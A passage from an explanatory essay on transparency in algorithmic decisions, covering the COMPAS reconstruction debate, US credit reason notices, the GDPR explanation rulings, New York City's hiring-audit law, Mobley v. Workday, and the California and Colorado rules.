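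The court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial, but the parties settled before a final judgment. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

The Houston opinion cites Loomis and notes that the score in that case was not the determining factor, whereas the dismissal letters in Houston gave the scores as the reason. The two rulings are therefore compatible, and a person's claim to check a score is stronger the more the decision rests on it. A judge can weaken that claim by saying that the score made no difference.

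### Reconstructing COMPAS from its scores

If a model is secret, outsiders can still try to infer it from its outputs. Rudin and colleagues did this with ProPublica's Broward County data, to which they added probation records from the county clerk. They started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives this formula for the raw violence score, with *w* standing for undisclosed weights that may all differ:

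**score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)**

The last three inputs are subscales, each of which combines several answers. The general recidivism score has the same form but uses criminal involvement, substance abuse, and vocation and education. The software converts each raw score to the 1-to-10 score that judges see.

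The reconstruction relied on the fact that only the two age terms lower the score. Among defendants aged 30, the one with the lowest score should be someone with no points on any subscale who was first arrested at 30. That person's score shows the effect of age alone. The researchers plotted every defendant's raw score against age and traced the lower edge of the points. If the guide's formula were literally true, that edge would be a straight line.

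The general score fell with age at a slowing rate, by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, 0.033 a year from then until about 50, and 0.021 a year afterwards. The violence score fell faster among the youngest defendants, by about 0.2 a year until nearly 22.

They then subtracted this age curve from everyone's score and trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder from criminal history. Adding age to these models hardly improved them, which suggested that the subtraction had removed age's effect. Adding race hardly helped either, reducing the typical error in the best model of the general score only from 0.521 to 0.506. Criminal history predicted the remainder poorly. They concluded that COMPAS depends on age in a nonlinear way, only weakly on criminal history, and at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

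The last conclusion contradicts ProPublica's regression, which found that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants of similar age and record. ProPublica sorted people into three broad age bands, so its regression ignored age differences within each band. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If Black defendants were also younger within each band, what appeared to be an effect of race could have been an effect of age.

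All this assumes that, at most ages, the data include someone with the lowest possible value on every subscale. It also assumes that each input adds its own separate amount and that none except age and age at first arrest can lower the score. The researchers had all four criminal involvement items and most of the violence items, but none of the 22 on work, education and substance abuse. They acknowledge that only COMPAS's designers could verify the result. Garrett adds in *Justice in Forensic Algorithms* that findings about one tool in one county may not extend to other tools, many of which are neither secret nor complex.

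The reconstruction is a good reason to distrust ProPublica's regression. It is weaker evidence that COMPAS treats the races alike, because the missing answers about jobs and schooling are the ones most likely to act as proxies for race. It also does not change ProPublica's error rates, which do not depend on the regression. Rudin and colleagues argue that the error-rate analysis fails too, since ProPublica would not have adjusted for age and criminal record unless it thought a score based on them was fair. That argument challenges ProPublica's reasoning but does not remove the racial gap in error rates. Their test of a fully transparent rule, which predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under, is more useful. The rule's false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, roughly half the gap ProPublica found for COMPAS.

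### Northpointe's answer

Jackson and Mendoza replied that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a full technical account, and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues answered that the description was an equation, which practitioners and reporters could misread just as they had. By mentioning transformations, Jackson and Mendoza came close to conceding the main finding, because a transformed age variable would produce a curved edge.

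Northpointe's more detailed objections were stronger. It noted that the models supposedly without age still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age. Rudin and colleagues said they could find no separate effect of that variable, but it could still have carried information about age. Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When the researchers reworked the general score using arrests, a clearer relationship with criminal history began to emerge. Their claim that COMPAS depends only weakly on past crimes is therefore doubtful.

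The two sides also disagreed about how many inputs COMPAS uses. Northpointe, by then renamed equivant, had already complained in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that critics wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. The company said that most of those answers assess what help a person needs, and that the risk assessment "has six inputs only". Rudin and colleagues conceded that the violence score uses at most 26 questionnaire items. The company was presumably counting each subscale as one input, although the formula in its guide has five inputs.

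Chouldechova objected in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* that a public formula would still not reveal how a judge weighs a risk score against everything else, because the score only informs the decision.

### How often wrong answers would affect a score

Rudin and colleagues also argue that long questionnaires invite mistakes. With more than 100 questions, they write, an error rate of even 1% could put multiple wrong entries on almost every person's form. This claim is too strong, even for the whole questionnaire. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one among *n* items is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For 130 items this is about 73%, and the chance of two or more is only 37%.

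If each item had a 1% chance of being wrong, a single risk score, which uses about 26 items, would have a 23% chance of containing at least one error and a 3% chance of containing two or more. Many of these errors would be too small to change anyone's score. The 1% rate is an illustration, not a measurement.

The researchers also looked for signs of errors and found defendants with long records and very low violence scores. One defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, scored 1. They thought such scores should be impossible unless someone had entered the data wrongly or left some out. Without the formula, they could not tell whether the scores were mistakes.

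Transparency makes data-entry errors easier to find but does not prevent them. In one California case, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a short, transparent scoring system. The court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander.

### COMPAS in 2026

COMPAS is still in use, and its weights are apparently still secret. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a draft study, reports that staff at the New Mexico jail use it to assign people to minimum, medium or maximum security. Severson says hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS, but cites sources from 2009 and 2019, so the current number is uncertain.

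In 2020, Rudin and colleagues welcomed what they understood to be an effort by Northpointe to patent its model, which would make the formula public while still protecting it. Six years later, Severson still describes the weights as proprietary, citing the 2020 reconstruction, but notes that Northpointe has published the general structure and the variables in each risk scale.

Jackson and Mendoza conducted the jail's previous validation in 2020. For the new one, Severson compared the security ratings with misconduct records across 40,170 bookings.

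## The case that people are owed reasons: credit law and the European rules

Many people who accept that a vendor may keep its formula secret still think that lenders and employers should tell applicants why they were refused. Reasons let applicants notice mistakes, as Glenn Rodríguez did when he found the wrong tick on his COMPAS form. They also give applicants something to argue against and help them plan. An applicant who knows she was refused because of her debts can pay some off before applying again.

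*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision. The two require different information. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the lender judged her correctly, while one who contests a refusal thinks the lender is wrong and needs evidence that would lead it to reverse the decision. Advice to pay off a credit card helps someone who has borrowed too much, but not someone whose credit file contains another person's debts.

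Courts and officials have to give reasons for other purposes too. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, 2023) lists better decisions, due process, evidence that a human exercised judgement, and greater authority for the decision-maker. An official who has to write down her reasons may notice that they are weak and decide differently. An explanation generated after a model has produced its output cannot improve that output, though it may still make the decision look more authoritative. Wasserman Rozen therefore urges regulators to reconsider the pursuit of a right to explanation. This is a good argument against treating generated explanations as a substitute for judgement, but it is weaker against the practical uses of reasons, since an applicant can spot a wrong entry in her file whether or not anyone deliberated over the decision.

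### Adverse action notices in US credit law

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. Under the Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either state the specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she has a right to them.

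The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender cannot leave out a principal reason because the applicant might not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If the age of her car counted heavily against her, the notice must name it.

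When a decision combines a score with human review, the commentary also requires the reasons to come from the stage the applicant failed. If her score fell in a borderline band and a loan officer then refused her, the reasons must come from both stages. If an automatic rule excluded her, for example because of a past bankruptcy, the notice must name that rule.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The CFPB says that listing those factors does not satisfy the lender's duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit.

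The duty is otherwise light. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, though the commentary states that more than four are unlikely to help. The regulation also does not require the lender to disclose the weights in its model.

### Choosing the reasons for one refusal

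Even a lender with a fully open scorecard has to decide which factors count as the reasons for a refusal. The applicant in the earlier example scored 400 points, 20 below the pass mark. The table compares her points with three benchmarks, using invented averages for the lender's other applicants.

| | Payment history | Debt use | Length of history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 170 | 110 | 120 | 400 |
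| Maximum points | 250 | 200 | 150 | 600 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 150 | 150 | 120 | 420 |
| Average of all applicants | 160 | 155 | 130 | 445 |

When her points are compared with the maximum, the main reasons for her refusal are debt use, where she was 90 points short, and payment history, where she was 80 short. Compared with applicants who just passed, however, she was 40 points behind on debt use, level on length and 20 points ahead on payment history, so only debt use counts as a reason.

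The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Any other method that gives substantially similar results to either is also acceptable. The commentary doesn't list measuring from the maximum, which would be hard to defend in this example because it selects payment history, on which the applicant did better than both comparison groups.

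The two listed methods can also produce different reasons. Compared with all applicants, she was 45 points behind on debt use and 10 behind on length of history, so the lender could cite both in a notice. Each of these lists accurately reflects the scorecard. They differ because the reasons depend on the standard the applicant is compared with, and the scorecard doesn't specify one. Anyone explaining a black box has to make the same choice.

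Both accepted methods can hide an error. Suppose, as before, that a wrongly recorded late payment cost this applicant the 20 points she needed. Neither method would list payment history as a reason for the refusal, because even with the error she scored higher on it than the applicants she was compared with. She might pay down a credit card and succeed next time without learning that the refusal was a mistake. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives her a better chance of finding the error, because the lender must tell her if it relied on outside information, such as a credit report.

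### The consumer bureau's guidance on complex models

The principal reasons for a refusal are harder to identify when the lender uses a neural network, which has no table of points. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) takes the position that lenders owe specific reasons whatever kind of model they use, and may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot identify those reasons. Under the circular, a lender cannot defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own model.

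A note for lenders on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, added that buying a model from another company did not excuse them either. This matters when a vendor keeps its formula secret even from the bank. The circular did not ban black boxes. It acknowledged that some lenders used post-hoc explanations, but warned that these only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation.

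A second circular, in 2023, dealt with the bureau's sample notices, which include a checklist of common reasons. The bureau said a lender could not tick the nearest box if that box did not reflect the real reason. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of the shops she used, even "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, and both were still on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list in June 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, which publishes guides for lawyers who represent borrowers, pointed out that the bureau had objected to issuing such guidance in general and had not criticised the content of any particular document (NCLC, 2025). The Act, Regulation B and the official commentary remain unchanged, and courts can still adopt the circulars' reasoning if they find it persuasive.

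A lender that uses a neural network in 2026 therefore still has to give accurate and specific reasons. But the bureau is less likely to act against a lender that fails to, since it said it was reducing its enforcement work and would not prioritise enforcing withdrawn guidance.

### The European dispute over a right to explanation

European law on automated decisions grew out of data protection law, not credit law. A French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing to assess a person's behaviour, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea beyond the courts. Its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018.

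Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Data protection authorities have said that the human involvement must be meaningful, so Article 22 still applies if an employee approves every score without thinking.

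Article 15 lets a person ask what data an organisation holds about her. If it makes decisions covered by Article 22, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require similar information around the time the organisation obtains the data.

Scholars disagreed about whether these provisions created a right to have an individual decision explained. Only Recital 71, in the regulation's non-binding preamble, mentions such a right explicitly. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the right did not exist, because the binding articles required only general information about how a system worked, which a company could provide before it decided anything. Critics answered that information is not meaningful unless it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest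 a decision.

Some national courts took the narrower view. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, cites an Amsterdam appeal court that required companies to disclose only the overall weights of the factors, not their effect in the individual case. Under that approach, the imaginary lender would have to tell the refused applicant that payment history is worth up to 250 of 600 points, but not that she scored 170 on it.

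The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, had to settle an earlier question in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked for details of the scoring, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. If so, OQ might get no explanation from either company, because the bureau had not made the decision and the lender did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

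In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The bureau then has its own duties to the person it scored. As in the Loomis and Houston cases, the person's rights depend on how heavily the decision rests on the score. A lender's decisions may still fall outside Article 22 if it really does weigh other evidence.

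### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The leading case on what an explanation must contain concerned a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Yet *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The court in Vienna that had to enforce this finding then asked the CJEU what information the agency had to give her.

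The CJEU ruled on 27 February in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to challenge the decision.

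According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, a company cannot meet this standard by handing over a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation, since most people could not follow either. The court suggested that telling the person how much different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the profile Dun & Bradstreet used differed from the one it showed CK, the agency would have to explain the difference too.

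The ruling largely ended the dispute over the GDPR. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the right in Europe now has real content, whereas India has no such right. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

If the imaginary lender were in Vienna, it would probably have to tell the refused applicant which entries in her file it had used and how they had affected her score, not just send her its table of points. She could then notice the wrongly recorded late payment, which a US notice might never mention. But she would have to ask for this information, whereas a US lender must send the reasons or tell her she is entitled to them.

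The CJEU also limited companies' ability to withhold information as a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. According to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, the court found this blanket exclusion contrary to EU law. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person may see.

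This procedure resembles the protective orders that Wexler wants US criminal courts to use, because someone independent of the vendor sees the secret material. It is stricter than the approach in Loomis, where the Wisconsin court accepted the vendor's secrecy once the defendant had seen his own answers. But the person may still never see the weights, and the procedure's value will depend on whether the authority or court can understand them.

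The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has since loosened its rules. According to Rijo, it replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions if they provide certain safeguards, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

### Newer European rights

Two later EU laws give people a right to an explanation even when a decision is not solely automated. One of them, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data (Article 18(8)), so a lender cannot avoid its duties by having an employee approve the score. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision, and can also ask for a person to intervene and for a review. These provisions have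 applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

The other right is in Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and public benefits. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand that the organisation, rather than the company that built the system, give her "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision.

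Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. Article 86 would therefore be used mainly in fields such as recruitment, where an applicant may have no equivalent right if a manager made the final choice with the help of a score.

It is uncertain when people can start using Article 86. The AI Act originally set the date as 2 August 2026. The EU then postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind, including hiring software, until December 2027, as reported in The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV — and It Has a Bias Problem* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so it is unclear whether the delay covers it. A job applicant who asks for an explanation in December 2026 may be told that the right does not apply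 for another year.

These US and European laws regulate what the person receives and don't require an interpretable model, so a lender may use a black box if it can explain the output accurately. The law may still encourage simpler models. Górski cites research in which banks tended to choose simple models that were accurate enough, although they valued simplicity mainly because it helped their own staff improve the models.

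### Explanations that satisfy the law but do not help

Several recent papers argue that an organisation can comply with these laws and still leave the person no better off. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction". Some explanations disclose only that the lender used an AI system, while others give weights and formulas that mean nothing to a borrower. Even if the lender clearly states that her age contributed 40% to the refusal, she learns what influenced the model but still doesn't know why the lender was entitled to refuse her.

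Górski compares the lender to a judge. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them to the outcome, but she doesn't have to report which neurons fired while she was deciding. If she consults an expert, she cannot simply write that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should likewise have to justify a refusal by citing the applicant's circumstances and the rules that apply to her. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) similarly argues that showing how different data would have changed a result does not show that the result was legitimate.

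Górski's evidence that people cannot use technical explanations is too indirect to support his conclusion. In one study he cites, lawyers were unsure what to make of passages in which software had highlighted the words that mattered most. Another involved tax lawyers, and neither tested whether someone refused credit can understand a short reason such as "debt use".

Under Górski's remedy, a bank could also write a sensible letter about affordability when its model had relied on something else, much as people in the photocopier experiment got their way with an empty reason. Regulation B guards against this by requiring the lender to name factors it actually scored. The comparison with a judge fails here too, because a bank can rerun its model without one of the facts to check whether the stated reason made any difference, and nobody can do that with a judge's mind. A borrower needs both a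 justification and some assurance that it describes the bank's actual decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues make a more precise criticism, asking whether several popular methods of post-hoc explanation can show that a particular decision was wrong. In one of their examples, an explanation indicates that a loan applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. She finds this absurd and suspects a fault in the model. Even if she is right, she has shown only that the model is wrong about someone similar to her. It may be too generous to people who ask for larger loans but still be right to refuse the loan she requested.

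The same problem arises when an explanation shows that a nearly identical applicant would have been approved. Sometimes a small difference justifies a different decision. A lender may accept an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old because the younger applicant cannot legally sign the contract. Without such a justification, the lender must have made a mistake about one of the two, but the explanation does not show which.

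The researchers identify three kinds of evidence that would give a lender better grounds to reverse its decision:

- The lender used incorrect data, and the model would have approved the applicant with the right data.
- The applicant has relevant information that the model never considered. A student whom software accuses of cheating, for example, might produce dated drafts of the essay.
- Other models that are just as good as the lender's would have approved her.

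A single dataset can support many equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices in training, such as which random numbers to start from, and different choices can lead to different answers about the same person. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, of which 70 refuse an applicant and 30 approve her. Her data justify only one of those answers under the lender's own standard of acceptable risk, so either the 70 refusals or the 30 approvals are wrong. A model drawn at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This reasoning depends on her data being correct and on the lender having no good reason to prefer the model it happened to use.

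Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that people be able to see their data, submit further evidence, learn how far equally good models disagree about them, and test the model with a limited number of alternative inputs. They argue that the GDPR already supports these rights, and that the explanation methods they studied do not satisfy the right to contest a decision. Their position goes further than that of the CJEU, which suggested that it could be appropriate to tell someone how different data would have changed the result. But the court does require companies to reveal which data they used, and the right to express a point of view may cover submitting further evidence.

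The remaining proposals would be expensive, because a lender would have to train and check many models instead of one. They could also let outsiders reconstruct a secret formula through repeated queries. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the burden could be significant, but reply that the right to contest a decision means little without the evidence these proposals would provide. They question whether a lender that cannot provide it should automate the decision at all.

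## Rules for hiring and work, and the new US state laws

US credit law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused. US lawmakers first regulated hiring software differently, by requiring employers to tell applicants about the tool and requiring tests for bias. Federal agencies already checked for discrimination by comparing the share of applicants an employer selected from each group. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applied the same comparison to software and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial decision tools. The rules that take effect in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027 rely less on testing and more on notices, access to information and human review.

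### What New York City's audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and it must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

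The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. An auditor calculates the ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two.

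Under the federal four-fifths rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's worked examples, software scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

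The impact ratio also contains less information than the error rates in the COMPAS dispute. ProPublica could compare risk scores with later arrests, but the ratio does not depend on whether the people selected could do the job. Software that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.

For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Few employers interview half of all applicants, so this comparison can be a poor guide to who gets interviewed. For example, if a tool scores 100 men and 100 women and the employer interviews the top 20, all 20 could be men even if 50 men and 50 women scored above the median.

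| | Above the median | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 55 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Women | 45 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Women's impact ratio | 0.82 | 0.33 |

The employer would publish the 0.82, although women were only a third as likely as men to get an interview.

### How the law has worked in practice

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked what 391 employers had posted in the law's first months. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

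The rest did not necessarily break the law. The city's rule applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that it is exempt, or doesn't use such a tool. The researchers call this "null compliance".

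Not publishing an impact ratio can also be cheaper for an employer. The researchers put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Publishing a low ratio may give potential plaintiffs evidence for such a case.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. This took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central register. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had reported that nearly all ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, and the 53% includes audits with only one low ratio.

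It is hard to know how far to trust the published ratios, because 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example with 100 men and 100 women, another 25 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 25 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 125, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. If all 25 were women it advanced, the ratio would be 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that under worst-case assumptions of this kind, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

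The city also lets auditors use invented test data when an employer has too few real applicants. Some audits generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which tends to make any tool look fair. Others pooled data from several employers, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible.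 This is a serious weakness because enforcement depends on complaints. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

A larger study has since examined selection rates with better data. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes Stanford research on more than four million applications to 150 employers that used the same vendor's software. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the software had recommended every racial group at the same rate.

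### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known US lawsuit over hiring software is against Workday, which supplies it to many employers. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's recommendation system discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs, all over 40, say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were almost always rejected without an interview, according to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

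The May 2025 order allowed Mobley to invite other older applicants to join the age claim. That claim rests on disparate impact, under which a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended it to. Judge Rita Lin said the central question was whether Workday's system disadvantaged applicants over 40. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday can later argue that the applicants' situations are too different for a joint case. Private lawsuits like this one have become more important since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

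Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, against disparate impact. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, HR Dive reported. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing summed up the result as "not much, carry on". A judge considering a motion to dismiss asks only whether the plaintiffs would have a legal claim if their allegations were true, so some commentators made too much of the ruling.

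In June, Lin also let the plaintiffs pursue nationwide claims under California law because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters, according to Miller (2026) in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*. On 6 July, she refused Workday an early appeal on the age claims. She had not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

One smaller ruling matters more for transparency. The plaintiffs had asked for Workday's own bias-testing data, but according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court found in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protected the data. This privilege keeps communications between a client and its lawyers confidential, so a company that tests its software under its lawyers' direction may be able to keep the results from the people it scored without having to claim a trade secret.

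### California's regulations

The board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, adopted rules on automated decisionmaking in July 2025 (*CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*). The rules apply to decisions about jobs, lending, housing, education and healthcare.

Many decisions will fall outside these rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the rules apply only to businesses covered by California's privacy act. These are businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households a year, or earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The technology must also replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A decision is exempt if a human reviewer knows how to interpret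 the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The law firm Manatt, in *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, compares this exemption to the focus on fully automated decisions in European data protection law.

A covered business must give notice before or when it collects the information it plans to process. The notice must explain which kinds of information affect the output, how the business will use that output, what role a human plays, and what happens to people who opt out. After the decision, a person can ask how the system processed her information, including the parameters and the output it produced for her, and how the business used that output.

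The business must also let people either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. It does not have to offer either option for a hiring tool it uses only to assess whether applicants can do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Many rejected applicants may therefore be entitled to an explanation but not a human review.

A separate California law, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers people who already have jobs. According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026), a manager who fires or disciplines a worker because of an AI system's output will have to support the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews. The law limits how far employers can rely on the software rather than requiring them to explain it.

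### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's more ambitious first attempt, SB 24-205, passed in 2024 and required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law firm Lathrop GPM reports that businesses criticised its broad duties to manage risks and carry out impact assessments. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the law was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April after a lawsuit challenged it. The state's attorney general had also agreed not to enforce it that summer. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler adds that a Trump administration order against state AI laws had complicated matters further.

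Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and focuses on notice, information and review. Existing discrimination law still applies. If a tool contributes to unlawful discrimination, courts will divide fault between the company that built it and the company that used it, and neither can shift liability for its own actions to the other by contract.

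Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* has no minimum company size. It covers the fields in California's rules, plus insurance and essential government services, and applies whenever a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

Suppose software gives a job applicant 58 points out of 100, and a recruiter with full authority over the decision reads her CV, weighs the score against it and turns her down. If the score counted but was not the main factor, New York's law would not apply. California's would not apply either, because the recruiter was involved in the decision. Colorado's would apply if the score affected the result.

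The company must tell people in advance that it uses the tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain how to find out the tool's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. This is less than US credit law requires of a lender. The rejected applicant would learn that a score played a part, but the Act doesn't explicitly entitle her to know what lowered it, such as a gap in her employment. The attorney general must issue rules on these disclosures by 1 January, and those rules could require more.

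She can correct inaccurate data, but not the score itself, and can request a human review. The reviewer must be trained, consider the primary evidence, avoid deferring to the software by default, and have enough information to understand the main factors behind its output. But the company owes her a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before he can sue, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the 2026–27 financial year, legislators gave his department $46,190 for this work, enough for less than half of one full-time post. Judging by New York's experience, this may be too little. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a pending legal challenge by the AI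 company xAI could delay the law.

### Spain and the European regulators

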